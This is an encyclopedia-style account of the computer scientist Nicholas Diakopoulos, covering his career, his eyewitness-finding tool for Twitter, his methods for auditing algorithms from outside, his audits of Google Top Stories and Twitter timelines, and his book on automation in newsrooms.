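# Nicholas Diakopoulos: career and work in computational journalism

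## Training, academic posts and honors

Nicholas Diakopoulos is a computer scientist who studies how algorithms and AI change journalism, and how journalists can hold algorithms to account. He is a professor of communication studies at Northwestern University, where he is also affiliated with computer science and directs the Computational Journalism Lab. He wrote a report for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism on how reporters can investigate algorithms, and later *Automating the News* (2019), a book about algorithms in newsrooms. His more recent work deals with generative AI.

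Diakopoulos works in computational journalism, which uses algorithms to help find, produce and distribute news under journalistic values such as accuracy and verification. Those values are central to his definition of the field in *Automating the News*. According to a review of the book, he defines it as research into how people produce information with algorithms that work "within the value system of journalism". The field overlaps with data journalism but is not identical to it. Jonathan Stray, who compiled a reading list for computational journalism in 2011, thought data journalism often involved spreadsheets more than algorithms. He compared calling all of it computational to calling a novel computational because the novelist used a word processor.

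Diakopoulos came to journalism from human-computer interaction, the branch of computer science that studies how people use computers and designs interfaces for them. Researchers in the field typically ask people how they work, build them a prototype and test it on a realistic task. Much of his early research on news followed that pattern.

### Georgia Tech and the start of a field

Diakopoulos earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at Brown University, then a master's degree and a PhD in computer science at Georgia Tech, according to the Northwestern School of Communication's profile, *Nicholas Diakopoulos*. At Brown he began researching how computers can manipulate images and video, Northwestern's student newspaper, The Daily Northwestern, reported. His interest in computer vision drew him to Georgia Tech. He continued to study it there with his advisor, Irfan Essa, but his interests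 shifted and he started publishing at conferences on human-computer interaction, according to a June 2019 Georgia Tech profile, *Diakopoulos Forges a Path to Combine Journalism and Artificial Intelligence*.

Diakopoulos's dissertation, *Collaborative Annotation, Analysis, and Presentation Interfaces for Digital Video* (2009), was about the quality of information in online video. The software he built for it let people transcribe a video, comment on doubtful claims in it and show those comments to other viewers.

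Diakopoulos's turn to news began in 2006. In 2019 he told Georgia Tech that he had been working on news graphics and interfaces when Essa came back from a meeting at CNN, where people had been talking about computational journalism. Essa was not sure what it was and encouraged him to find out. In an earlier account, IEEE-USA's *Diary of a Mass Media Fellow*, Diakopoulos wrote that he and Essa became interested in applying computer science to journalism in early 2006, and that "we called it" computational journalism. The phrase may therefore have come from CNN or from the two of them. Stray could trace it only to Georgia Tech, in 2006 or 2007.

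In spring 2007 Essa and Diakopoulos taught a course on computational journalism, which Georgia Tech describes as the first anywhere, and the university offered it again a year later. The students were computer scientists. Gordon (2008), in *Computation + Journalism = ?*, wrote that they learned how journalists work from readings and guest lectures, then developed ideas for technology that might improve that work. Rich Gordon, who taught at Medill, Northwestern's journalism school, was attempting something similar there with scholarships that brought programmers into a journalism degree.

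That same year, at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, Diakopoulos ran into Brad Stenger, another Georgia Tech graduate, who worked on *Wired* magazine's technology fair. Stenger liked the idea of the course and suggested an event, which became "Journalism 3G: The Future of Technology in the Field", a symposium held in Atlanta on February 22 and 23, 2008.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) helped pay for the meeting. In the grant abstract, which Essa reprints in *Funding*, the case for the meeting rests on "information quality", a concern both professions already had under different names. Computer scientists judged information by its accuracy, reliability, comprehensiveness, currency and validity, and journalists by its accuracy, fairness, thoroughness and transparency. According to the abstract, unvetted blogs, podcasts and videos had also lowered the quality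 of the information citizens receive. Diakopoulos was working on a similar problem in his dissertation.

Stenger gave a more practical account of the program when Brainard (2008) interviewed him a week after the event for *Wiring Journalism 2.0*. The program's five themes were newsgathering, speed and workflow, social networking, interactive multimedia and data visualization, and he said each had a counterpart in computer science. For newsgathering it was "sensemaking", the study of how people get from not understanding a problem to understanding it. He thought the new field was essentially about tools that handle streams of information. A newspaper's information graphic had always been a one-off, but a computational one would keep running, taking in past, current and future data.

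Gordon, who moderated a panel, was more wary. Gordon wrote that computer scientists who think about journalism often seem most interested in software that copies what journalists do or makes them unnecessary. One of the two examples was Google News, whose creator, Krishna Bharat, spoke at the symposium. Gordon also criticized news organizations, saying that most kept their programmers on payroll and billing systems and away from the journalism. Stenger made much the same complaint about newsroom IT departments. Diakopoulos has mostly worked on Gordon's side of this argument, building software to help reporters.

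Georgia Tech's 2019 profile puts attendance at over 100, while Gordon (2009), in *Journalism, Technology Starting to Add Up*, puts it at more than 200. The figures do not strictly contradict each other, but Gordon's is the better one to use because Gordon was there and wrote less than two years after the event.

Duke University drew on ideas from the Atlanta symposium when it created a professorship in the field, which went to Sarah Cohen, a former database editor at *The Washington Post*. Duke also held its own workshop in July 2009. The symposium became a series that was still running when Georgia Tech published its profile in 2019.

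### Ten weeks at the Sacramento Bee

On June 15, 2009, Diakopoulos began ten weeks as a reporter at *The Sacramento Bee* in California. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) sent him there through its Mass Media Fellows program, which places young scientists and engineers in newsrooms for a summer. IEEE-USA, the American arm of the engineers' professional society, sponsored his fellowship. He wrote about the health benefits of olive oil, video games as mental exercise for older adults, and water in the Sacramento Valley. He found it hard to give every story the local angle the regional paper wanted, because science often has none.

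His last story of the summer combined his two trades. Local officials had changed the rules on when residents could water their lawns, in a region where water is a contentious subject. Diakopoulos set out to find the time of day when watering wastes the least water. He found a model in an irrigation research journal and did some reporting to learn what values to give its parameters. He ran the model on historical hourly records of temperature, humidity and wind speed, which matter because hot, dry or windy air carries off water before it reaches the roots. Readers got an interactive simulation that showed how much water they would save by watering at one hour instead of another.

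By his account, the local government was surprised and "came clean", admitting that it had changed the policy more to save money on pumping than for any other reason. He adds that the story forced officials to reconsider, but does not say what they did next. He was writing for the society that had sponsored him, so his claim about the story's effect deserves some caution. A reporter could use a published model and public weather records to check whether the policy fitted the case for conservation, without a leak or a whistleblower, and officials then had to give their actual reason.

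### Rutgers, and possibly Bergen first

After the summer, Diakopoulos went to Rutgers University in New Jersey as a Computing Innovation Fellow. The fellowship program used federal stimulus money to give new computing PhDs research jobs during the recession. He was a fellow from 2009 to 2011, according to the University of Maryland's later announcement that it had appointed him, which Essa reposted in *Computational Journalist Nick Diakopoulos Appointed Assistant Professor*.

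The timing of his work at the University of Bergen in Norway is less clear. According to Georgia Tech's profile, he left the United States for an assistant professorship there, expecting to stay a while, and came back when the Rutgers money arrived. A 2013 conference biography, the Online News Association's *Nick Diakopoulos*, lists Rutgers first, then the City University of New York (CUNY), then Bergen, though the list may not be chronological. His fellowship in Sacramento ran until late August 2009 and he was at Rutgers before the end of that year, so any stay in Norway between them lasted a few months at most. He most likely had two periods at Bergen, a short one before Rutgers and a longer association afterwards, but no source describes both.

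### A tool for finding eyewitnesses

Diakopoulos's best documented early system, Seriously Rapid Source Review (SRSR), dates from his years at Rutgers. People at the scene of breaking news often post about it before any reporter arrives, but their posts are scattered among thousands from people who are nowhere near. Diakopoulos worked on this problem with Mor Naaman, also at Rutgers, and Munmun De Choudhury, then at Microsoft. They presented SRSR at CHI in *Finding and assessing social media information sources in the context of journalism* (2012).

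Unlike most search tools, which sort posts, SRSR sorted people. A reporter looking at an event on Twitter could narrow the list to ordinary people, to journalists and bloggers, to organizations or to likely eyewitnesses. The screen showed several cues beside each account. *Rapidly Verifying the Credibility of Information Sources on Twitter*, an iRevolution blog post by a researcher working on a similar classifier, describes them in some detail. Small pie charts showed the three places where most of the account holder's Twitter contacts lived. An icon marked probable eyewitnesses, and a panel listed the five people, places or organizations the account had mentioned most.

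Two programs produced these labels. One assigned each account a type using a "nearest neighbor" method, which gave a new account the type of the hand-labeled accounts it most resembled. It compared accounts by their network of contacts, how active they were, how they interacted with others, the names they mentioned and the topics they covered. De Choudhury was the first author of a short companion paper on this program, *Unfolding the event landscape on twitter* (De Choudhury, Diakopoulos and Naaman, 2012). The other program looked for eyewitnesses, whom the team defined as "people who see, hear, or know by personal experience and perception".

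To evaluate the tool, the three had journalists use it on a realistic reporting scenario. The journalists valued the eyewitness label and the pie charts. One said that somebody with no friends in the region would be "not nearly as authoritative", and that an account with half its friends in the disaster area would get an immediate look. This rule of thumb is sensible, but it would underrate a tourist caught in an earthquake. Diakopoulos told the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, that the tool was meant to augment reporters' existing methods and "to give them additional cues", according to Marketing Mag's *Twitter-combing tool to help journalists find breaking news*.

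Sources attach the accuracy figures to different parts of the system. Zubiaga (2018), in *Mining Social Media for Newsgathering*, a review of the field, gives a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.32 on data from the 2011 riots in England, and attributes both to the program that sorted accounts by type. Marketing Mag, following Poynter, attributes the 89% to the detection of eyewitnesses. The second reading is more likely, because it comes from a report for which Poynter spoke to Diakopoulos, and because one would expect a cautious search for something rare to have high precision and low recall.

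Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are eyewitnesses, and recall is the share of all eyewitnesses that the program flags. With these figures, if 100 eyewitnesses were posting about a riot, the program would flag about 36 accounts. Of those, 32 would be eyewitnesses and 4 would not, and the program would miss the other 68 eyewitnesses.

The three researchers thought this tradeoff acceptable because a journalist wants a few sources with high certainty and doesn't need to find them all. That seems right for a reporter on deadline who needs two people to call. The argument is weaker if the 68 witnesses the software misses differ from the 32 it finds, for instance because they write in slang or in another language. Coverage would then lean toward witnesses the software can recognize.

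Other researchers achieved higher recall. Zubiaga describes a classifier for the Occupy Wall Street protests that found an average of 68% of the users on the ground, even though they made up less than 5% of those tweeting. In *Witness Identification in Twitter* (2016), Fang, Nourbakhsh and colleagues at Thomson Reuters quoted the SRSR team's definition of a witness and built a detector for live streams, which they said nobody had yet done. Only 401 of their 119,101 tweets about disasters, accidents and crimes came from witnesses. They reported an average F-score, which combines precision and recall, of 89.7% on events not used to train the system. SRSR's precision and recall give an F-score of about 47%. The gap is wide, but the comparison is rough because Fang and colleagues classified single tweets about emergencies, while SRSR classified people.

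Tolmie, Procter and colleagues made a different criticism in *Supporting the Use of User Generated Content in Journalistic Practice*. They counted SRSR among the work closest to theirs, but thought it put less weight on verification. They had observed 15 journalists at a Swiss online news organization in 2014 and found that the journalists verified information at every stage, from choosing a story to correcting it after publication. Their own dashboard, which they presented at CHI in 2017, scored how likely a rumor was to be true. The criticism is fair, because SRSR helped a reporter decide whom to ask, and an honest person at the scene can still be wrong about what happened. Reuters meanwhile spent two years building its own tool to spot and check breaking news on Twitter, according to Nieman Lab's *Reuters built its own algorithmic prediction tool* (2016).

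### New York, Maryland and Northwestern

After Rutgers, Diakopoulos took up a research fellowship at CUNY's journalism school. In 2012 he published a white paper, *Cultivating the Landscape of Innovation in Computational Journalism*, with the school's Tow-Knight Center for Entrepreneurial Journalism. Gianchandani (2012) brought it to computer scientists' attention in *Bringing Computer Science and Journalism Together*, describing it as a paper on what their field and journalism have in common. By 2013 Diakopoulos was an independent consultant and a Tow Fellow at Columbia's journalism school, where he wrote his report on investigating algorithms.

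His first tenure-track job in the United States was at the University of Maryland's Philip Merrill College of Journalism. The college appointed him some time between the 2013 biography and August 2015, when he signed a job advertisement as an assistant professor there. He also held affiliate posts in information studies and computer science and had kept the Columbia fellowship.

At Maryland he worked on readers' comments, which many publishers then regarded as a nuisance. He wanted to persuade them that investing in comments would benefit them financially and encourage civil behavior, according to *Computational and Data Journalism*, a page from the university's Human-Computer Interaction Lab. His software, CommentIQ, helped journalists find comments worth using, and *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* took part in the project. He launched a Twitter bot, @AnecbotalNYT, that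 used CommentIQ to pick out personal stories from comments on *New York Times* articles.

He also kept working in his original specialty, human-computer interaction. With Ben Shneiderman, a senior figure in the field, he co-wrote the sixth edition of the textbook *Designing the User Interface*, which Northwestern University's *Nicholas Diakopoulos* lists among his works. He told Georgia Tech that working on it had taken the mystery out of writing a book and led him to try one of his own.

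Northwestern hired him as an assistant professor in 2017. He was an associate professor by the academic year 2022–23, which he spent on sabbatical at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR), according to Internet Policy Review's *Nicholas Diakopoulos*. By February 2025 he was a full professor, according to the Online News Association's *Nicholas Diakopoulos*, a biography last edited that month. He also directs graduate studies for Northwestern's PhD program in Technology and Social Behavior. He has kept his connection with Bergen through a part-time post that began at associate level and that IViR's *Prof. N.A. Diakopoulos* now lists as a professorship.

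Diakopoulos was running a Computational Journalism Lab at the University of Maryland by August 2015, when he circulated an advertisement for someone to help set the strategic direction of "the Computational Journalism Lab at UMD". Diakopoulos (2015), *Computational Journalist / Research Scientist*, listed projects on algorithmic accountability reporting, news-writing bots and data science. The name and much of the agenda therefore came with him from Maryland. The usual founding date, 2017, is that of the Northwestern lab, which the student newspaper, The Daily Northwestern, reported he founded after arriving at the university. The newspaper reported that the lab had about 12 PhD students and undergraduates from several disciplines, who choose their own projects and meet a few times a quarter to present them.

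### Honors

In 2019 the NSF gave Diakopoulos a CAREER award, its grant for promising early-career faculty, worth $549,562 over five years. The grant funded work on tools that point reporters to possible stories.

*Automating the News* won the 2020 Tankard Book Award, which the US-based Association for Education in Journalism and Mass Communication gives for books in its field. The evidence for the award is thin. The Portobello Bookshop's listing for the book names the award and the year, but the Northwestern School of Communication only calls the book "award-winning".

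## How to investigate an algorithm from outside

As a Tow Fellow at Columbia, Diakopoulos worked out how a reporter can investigate a computer program without seeing its code. In *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* (Diakopoulos, 2013), he argued for journalism that examines how an algorithm behaves, what mistakes it makes and who is responsible for them. The wider aim, algorithmic accountability, is to hold the people and organizations behind an algorithm responsible for its decisions. He signed the report in December 2013, and the Tow Center published it in 2014.

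The report opens with websites that collected police mug shots and charged people to take them down. Several states had passed laws against the practice. Google then changed its ranking so that the sites appeared lower in its search results. Diakopoulos was interested in the power a company could exercise with one update and in how little the public knew about it, though he did not object to the outcome.

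### Four kinds of decision

Diakopoulos divided what algorithms do into four basic decisions: prioritization, classification, association and filtering.

Prioritization ranks things so that some get attention at the expense of others. New York City ranked buildings for fire inspection, and the share of inspections that led to eviction orders rose from 13% to 70%. But every ranking depends on criteria that somebody chose. The city's education department scored teachers on how much they had contributed to their students' learning. A teacher's scores for different classes had a correlation of only 24%, so they were very noisy. Outsiders could not see the criteria, so they could not find out why.

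Classification assigns something to a category. YouTube's Content ID, for instance, scans uploaded videos and labels those that contain copyrighted music. Association links one thing to another. Diakopoulos took his example from a scenario in an IBM marketing paper about social services software. The software connected a would-be foster parent to his brother, a convicted felon, through a shared address and phone number, and the paper recommended against approving the applicant. Filtering includes or leaves out information, as when the Chinese platform Weibo scans posts for objectionable content before they appear. A single system often combines several of these decisions. Content ID, for example, classifies a video and may then remove it.

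Content ID makes a false positive error when it labels a fair-use video as infringing, and a false negative error when it passes an infringing video as fair use. Engineers can tune a classifier to make fewer mistakes of one kind, but it will then usually make more of the other. Whoever chooses the setting is making a value judgment, because a strict setting favors the music company and a lenient one favors the uploader.

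SRSR, the eyewitness finder Diakopoulos had helped build, involved the same tradeoff, but a mistake there only meant that a reporter lost a possible source. In *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, a 2016 article for *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main US society for computer scientists, Diakopoulos described a much more serious mistake, in which a system wrongly classified a Boston man's driver's license as fraudulent. The man could not work until he had sorted it out.

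### Why disclosure is not enough

Diakopoulos supported more openness from organizations about how their algorithms work, but he saw three obstacles. First, companies protect trade secrets, and the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to federal records, lets agencies withhold trade secrets in software they get from suppliers. Second, disclosure may help people game a system. He cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Third, explaining an algorithm takes an agency far more work than publishing a spreadsheet with a page of notes, and readers have to work to understand the explanation.

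Laws that require disclosure may also achieve little without enforcement. A 2007 law requires US agencies to report on their data mining. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported in 2012 that it had done none, and Diakopoulos contrasted this with the data mining at the National Security Agency (NSA) shown in documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The comparison is a little loose, because the report covered the Director's office, not the NSA.

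By 2016 he was less worried about gaming. He pointed out that people cannot game a criterion they cannot control, and that if credit agencies published their criteria, people would have to behave responsibly with money to improve their scores.

### From a target to a story

Diakopoulos's alternative was reverse engineering, or working out how a system behaves by comparing its inputs with its outputs. A reporter first chooses a target by asking how many people the algorithm affects, how seriously, and whether it could discriminate or make costly mistakes. A decision that breaks an expectation about how the system should work is a good sign. The reporter then samples inputs and outputs and searches the results for a story.

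Diakopoulos had himself investigated the suggestions that Google and Bing offer as a user types. Both companies had said they filtered out pornography, so he tested that claim with 110 sex-related words from academic and slang sources. He submitted the words to both search engines through their APIs, which let one program query another, and counted a word as blocked if it produced no suggestions. Many obvious words were blocked, but others were not. When he added "child" to the queries, some of the suggestions led to child sexual abuse material, which is illegal. He used the companies' own policies and the law to judge which results mattered.

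Diakopoulos entered 348 words for violent actions and got about 14,000 results. He kept only those that mentioned people or animals, which left fewer than 1,000 to read.

A sample also has to match what users see. Google's API returned 20 suggestions, but users saw only four or ten, so Diakopoulos did not report the rest. Michael Keller, then at The Daily Beast, had more trouble finding words that the iPhone would not spell-correct, because Apple's API listed some words as uncorrected that the phone did correct when somebody typed them. He eventually ran simulated iPhones on several computers, with a script that typed and tapped as a person would.

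In the search engine test, Diakopoulos could choose the inputs and record the outputs. He thought data journalists most often have only the outputs. News organizations, for example, obtained the New York teachers' scores through a public records request, but not the data used to calculate them. In such cases, reporters have to learn about the inputs from interviews and documents. Diakopoulos recommended using these even when a reporter can see both the inputs and the outputs, because testing a system does not reveal what its designers intended.

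### Staples prices and campaign emails

*The Wall Street Journal* examined whether online stores charged different people different prices. Its reporters could observe both inputs and outputs, but they had to construct the inputs. They routed visits through servers in different places so that a store's website would treat them as local customers, and they built profiles of imaginary shoppers with different browsing histories. They first looked for sites where the price of an item varied by location in a way that did not look random, then wrote custom code to study each of those sites in detail. At Staples, the office supply chain, the distance to a rival's store correlated most strongly with price and explained about 90% of the pattern.

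A store may be running its own price experiments or changing prices by the hour, and either can look like a pattern. Diakopoulos suggested sending all the queries at once to reduce the effect of hourly changes. Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014) dates the investigation to 2013 in its text, but its endnotes date the *Journal*'s articles to 2012. The earlier date is more likely because one of the links includes a December 2012 date.

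ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, had less information to work with when it investigated Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign, which was sending slightly different versions of the same email to different people and would not explain why. ProPublica asked recipients to forward their emails and collected thousands. It also surveyed the recipients about their demographics, where they lived and whether they had donated or volunteered. The emails were the outputs, and the survey answers stood in for the inputs, which the campaign did not disclose.

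In one case the reporters said that the campaign was targeting by age. After the election they learned that it had used donation history, which was correlated with age. If older supporters were more likely to have donated, a program that sorted only by donations would send older people different emails without using their age. Reporters who relied on the correlation between age and email would identify the wrong input, even though the correlation was real.

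Separating the effect of age from that of donation history would require recipients of the same age with different donation records, and recipients with the same record but different ages. Diakopoulos preferred experiments because an experimenter could create such recipients. ProPublica depended on real people who volunteered their emails, but its survey did ask about donations, so a closer comparison within age groups might have raised doubts. Even an experiment would not have shown why the campaign had chosen that variable. Scott Klein, the ProPublica editor who told Diakopoulos about the mistake, had considered using software to detect gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts for political advantage, but decided against it because "it is a motive, not a shape".

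The Staples result has a weaker version of the same problem. The *Journal* could choose where a visit appeared to come from, but places near a rival's store may also differ from other places in income or population density. A 90% fit makes distance a very good explanation of the prices, but it does not prove that Staples's software measured distance.

### What organizations could disclose

In the 2016 article, Diakopoulos proposed a law that would let outsiders run such experiments on government systems. FOIA covers existing documents but doesn't require an agency to create new ones. If a program inferred someone's race, used it in a decision and never saved it, a records request would not reveal the inference. Under his "Freedom of Information Processing Act", members of the public could submit test data that the agency would have to run through its algorithm. A reporter could submit two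 records identical except for race and compare the results. ProPublica had lacked this control over the inputs.

He thought publishing source code would be "overkill" in many, if not most, cases. Carmakers publish crash test results without explaining how they engineered their cars, and he wanted similar information about algorithms, such as error rates. He did not expect companies to volunteer anything embarrassing, so he suggested regulators could require disclosure or routine audits for important decisions such as credit scoring.

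Diakopoulos also showed that a reporter could investigate an algorithm without the company's help. Uber had said that its surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high, encouraged more drivers to go online. He analyzed a month of prices in Washington, D.C., and concluded that surge pricing mainly moved drivers who were already working. Neighborhoods with lower surge prices would have fewer cars and longer waits.

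News organizations use algorithms too, and Diakopoulos wanted them to meet similar standards. In spring 2015 he led a workshop at the Tow Center where about 50 people from the news media and academia discussed automated articles, simulations and predictions in stories, and algorithms that select content. In a 2016 article based on the workshop, he listed five things an organization could disclose: human involvement, the data, the model, its inferences, and whether an algorithm is in use at all. The academic study, which he and Michael Koliska published in 2017, had four layers instead. An organization could describe its data, the model that processes them, the inferences the model makes, including errors and uncertainty, and the interface through which readers see this information. Human involvement was no longer a separate category because the two researchers found people's choices in every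 layer. Workshop participants also worried that organizations had little incentive to disclose and that readers would be overwhelmed.

In a 2016 Columbia Journalism Review article, Diakopoulos used a BuzzFeed News investigation of tennis to show how journalists can explain their methods without overwhelming readers. BuzzFeed had searched for players whose matches repeatedly had suspicious swings in the betting odds. It linked the story to a short, accessible explanation, then to a detailed method, then to the code, so readers could stop at whatever level they wanted. BuzzFeed withheld the players' names because the statistics did not prove match fixing, but Stanford undergraduates used the published material to identify all 15.

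Diakopoulos suggested that one could see this as a way for others to take on the legal risk of naming people. That interpretation is generous to BuzzFeed, and he set aside the possible harm to the players, who were publicly linked to match fixing on evidence that BuzzFeed had not considered strong enough.

### Auditing Google's Top Stories

At Northwestern, his lab developed the method into larger algorithm audits, which are planned tests that sample a system's outputs to measure a pattern such as bias or concentration. *Search as News Curator* (Trielli and Diakopoulos, 2019) audited Top Stories, the box of news articles that Google shows above or among its search results.

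Each day from October 30 to November 30, 2017, one researcher picked trending hard news stories from Google Trends and chose a search term for each. A program searched for each term every minute for 24 hours and recorded the three articles in Google's Top Stories box. It used a browser with no history and no Google account to limit personalization. The audit covered 188 different search terms and recorded 6,302 links and 927,494 impressions (single appearances of an article).

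Of 678 news sources, 20 received 52.1% of the impressions. CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* received 23%. None of the top 20 was a local outlet. Search terms returned articles from 19 sources on average, but a few sources could still receive most of the impressions. Searches for Rex Tillerson, then the US secretary of state, returned articles from 38 sources, but the *Times* and CNN received three-quarters of the impressions.

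To measure political leaning, the researchers used ratings from an earlier study of which news sites liberal and conservative Facebook users shared. By that measure, 62.4% of impressions went to left-leaning sources and 11.3% to right-leaning ones, with the rest unrated. Google might have favored the left, or there might have been more left-leaning news to choose from, so the researchers compared Google's selection with GDELT, a database of news from around the world. Left-leaning articles outnumbered right-leaning ones by 2.2 to 1 in GDELT and 3.2 to 1 in Top Stories. They concluded that Google may have slightly increased an existing imbalance. Even this is uncertain, because only about 16% of the GDELT articles came from rated sources, compared with 68% of those in Top Stories.

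Trielli and Diakopoulos also measured how time in the Top Stories box related to an article's traffic from Google. Chartbeat, a company that tracks traffic for publishers, supplied data on 2,639 of the articles. In their statistical model, each extra minute in the box was associated with 0.17% more visits from Google. Over an hour this compounds to 10.7%, or 15.5% for an article in the middle position. These are correlations, and they could partly reflect Google promoting articles that people were already clicking on.

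### Auditing Twitter timelines

In *More Accounts, Fewer Links*, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021) studied a personalized system, so they could not use a blank browser. Instead, they created "sock puppets", accounts that a researcher controls and sets up to resemble real users.

They began with more than 20 million accounts that followed members of the US Congress and took a random sample of 10,000, of which 9,020 were public. Software grouped these by whom they followed and found four left-leaning and four right-leaning communities. In each community the researchers picked the user whose follows most resembled everyone else's, then built a puppet that followed the same accounts. Twice a day from April 10 to May 11, 2020, they collected the first 50 tweets in each puppet's algorithmic timeline and the first 50 in its chronological one.

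| Average across the eight puppets | Chronological | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets with a link to another site | 51% | 18% |
| Different accounts seen over the month | 663 | 1,169 |
| Share of tweets from the ten most common accounts | 52% | 24% |
| Tweets on four COVID-19 topics | 39% | 32% |
| Tweets from accounts seen on both left and right | 31% | 18% |

The algorithm therefore showed users tweets from more accounts but fewer links to outside sites. A reader would see about 25 outside links in 50 tweets on the chronological timeline and nine on the algorithmic one. In the algorithmic timeline, 55% of tweets came from accounts the puppet did not follow. Among the COVID-19 topics, tweets about deaths and health became less common, while tweets about politics rose from 15% to 17%. The paper's introduction gives lower figures for the ten most common accounts, 45% and 21%, but the fall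 is about as large.

Eight accounts is a small sample. *How we Audited Twitter's Timeline Curation Algorithm*, published in Towards Data Science, reports in response that all eight showed the main effects, but notes that they could not capture patterns across the whole platform. This defense is reasonable because, if the algorithm had no effect on links and each puppet were equally likely to see more or fewer, the chance of all eight seeing fewer would be 1 in 256. The result is good evidence of the direction of the effect, but much weaker evidence of its size for Twitter's users in general. The puppets also never liked or clicked on anything, so the audit could not measure how the algorithm responds to a user's behavior.

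Both audits describe platforms as they used to be. Google had already expanded Top Stories from three links to ten by the time the first audit was published. The second would be hard to repeat, because Bandy and Diakopoulos used Twitter's API to see whom people followed and to identify tweets from accounts a puppet did not follow. Twitter ended free access to the API in 2023, the year it became X. Some recent research on its algorithm covers the period before the name change. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) examines which accounts were visible then. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) covers the 2022 midterm elections, and found that the accounts a user followed affected the political slant of the timeline more than the algorithm did. Bandy and Diakopoulos had reached a similar conclusion about echo chambers. Auditors have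 also studied other platforms, as in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Reddit's r/popular feed.

Researchers can also ask users for help. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang et al., 2024) studied the timelines of 243 real users and also found fewer links to outside news in the algorithmic version. Real accounts have the history of likes and clicks that the puppets lacked. But researchers cannot change one thing about a volunteer and leave everything else the same, a problem ProPublica also faced with its emails.

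### Seeing and governing

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made the main case against this emphasis on transparency in *Seeing without knowing*, an article in *New Media & Society*. They argue that calls for transparency rest on the doubtful assumption that seeing a system leads to understanding it, and that understanding it leads to the power to govern it. They cite Diakopoulos's 2016 article among these calls.

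Disclosure can fail to make an organization accountable. An organization can release so much material that nobody finds the important part. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and decide what to do. Even if they understand it, a company that is not vulnerable to public shame can carry on as before. Ananny and Crawford prefer to look "across" a system, at the people and institutions it connects as well as its code.

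Diakopoulos had already accepted some of this. His 2013 report covered the difficulty of understanding disclosures, and he expected journalists to interpret them for the public, as business reporters do with company accounts. He also treated algorithms as products of human choices and wanted organizations to name the people responsible. Most importantly, his method does not require looking inside the algorithm. Trielli and Diakopoulos learned a good deal about who benefits from Google's news selection without seeing any of its code.

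The objection about power is harder to answer. Trielli and Diakopoulos suggested that Google could relax its preference for new articles, since 83.5% of impressions went to articles less than a day old, but Google had no obligation to do so. Compulsory audits would help, and so would Diakopoulos's proposed law, though it would apply only to government. Outside audits can also reveal a pattern without explaining it. The Google study could not determine whether CNN and the *Times* dominated because they had learned to produce what the algorithm favors or because of the signals Google chose. Those explanations call for different remedies, and finding out which is right would probably require information from inside Google.

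## Automation in newsrooms: the 2019 book and the lab's reporting tools

In *Automating the News*, which Harvard University Press published in June 2019, Diakopoulos shifted his focus from algorithms that reporters investigate to those they use in their work. He argued that algorithms carry the values of the people who design them, and that news work can be divided into tasks, only some of which are suitable for automation. He expected people and software to work together, which he called hybrid journalism.

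In *Hybridization*, the first chapter of his 2019 book, Diakopoulos distinguishes calculation from judgment. Deciding whether a reader's comment is toxic takes judgment because there is often no right answer, unlike when converting a scanned page into text. To assess comments, *The New York Times* uses software that learns from those its moderators have flagged. Researchers had found that men and women rate toxicity slightly differently, so a program that learns mostly from men's ratings will apply men's standards to every comment.

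Newsrooms could deliberately build journalistic values into their software. The designers of a program that searches a database for stories have to define "newsworthy" precisely before the program runs, whereas journalists usually justify their choices afterwards. Editors can argue about a written definition and change it, but it may leave out values that are hard to quantify. Diakopoulos gave the example of a local story that everyone in a town should see, whatever their interests. He thought algorithms could not yet calculate that kind of importance, so a person should decide.

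Diakopoulos's main example of dividing work between people and computers was the Panama Papers, a 2016 investigation of offshore companies that drew on 11.5 million leaked documents. About 30 computers turned scanned pages into searchable text, while close to 400 journalists decided whom to search for and worked out what the connections meant. He followed the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane in thinking that people would keep an advantage in complex communication, such as persuading a reluctant source to talk, and in solving unfamiliar problems with expert knowledge.

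Dividing work among people can also make it worse. Microsoft researchers once split the coverage of local events among reporters, curators, writers and a manager, and the reporters lacked the background to know how to cover an event. Steven Rich, a database editor at *The Washington Post*, found a task that was easier to separate. He needed to send about 15 public records requests a week to police departments, so he wrote a script that filled in and sent the letters, while a person still read the replies and entered the data.

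### Finding stories in data

The book's second chapter, *Journalistic Data Mining* (Diakopoulos, 2019), describes an investigation by *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution*. The reporter Danny Robbins had found about 70 doctors in Georgia whom patients had accused of sexual abuse. Nearly all states said they kept no such data, so his colleague Jeff Ernsthausen wrote programs that downloaded more than 100,000 disciplinary documents from medical boards' websites. Reading them all would have taken thousands of hours.

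Reporters read several hundred documents and tagged each as interesting or not. Ernsthausen chose words that helped distinguish the two groups, and a statistical model learned from the tags how much weight to give each word. Some words were ambiguous. "Breast", for example, could indicate misconduct or negligent cancer treatment. The model classified documents with 84% accuracy and reduced the number to review to about a tenth. After months of reading and reporting, the newspaper identified more than 2,400 doctors whom regulators had disciplined for sexual misconduct. About half of them still had licenses.

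The accuracy figure does not show how many cases were in the about 90,000 documents the team set aside. The newspaper could say there were at least 2,400 such doctors, which was enough for the story, but its method was less suited to estimating the total.

Other newsrooms use software to watch for changes. Newsworthy, a Swedish service, looks for unusual figures in local statistics on crime, employment and house prices. In a pilot it sent reporters 30 to 100 leads per dataset each month, and the man who runs it estimated that 10% to 50% became stories. The Marshall Project, which covers criminal justice, built Klaxon to monitor the websites of corrections departments and supreme courts in all 50 US states, but its editors and reporters still decide whether a change matters.

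### From company accounts to a published article

Automated writing software goes further and produces text for readers. The Associated Press (AP) began automating its reports on company earnings in 2014. Diakopoulos (2019) compares the simpler systems to Mad Libs, the game in which players fill the gaps in a prewritten text.

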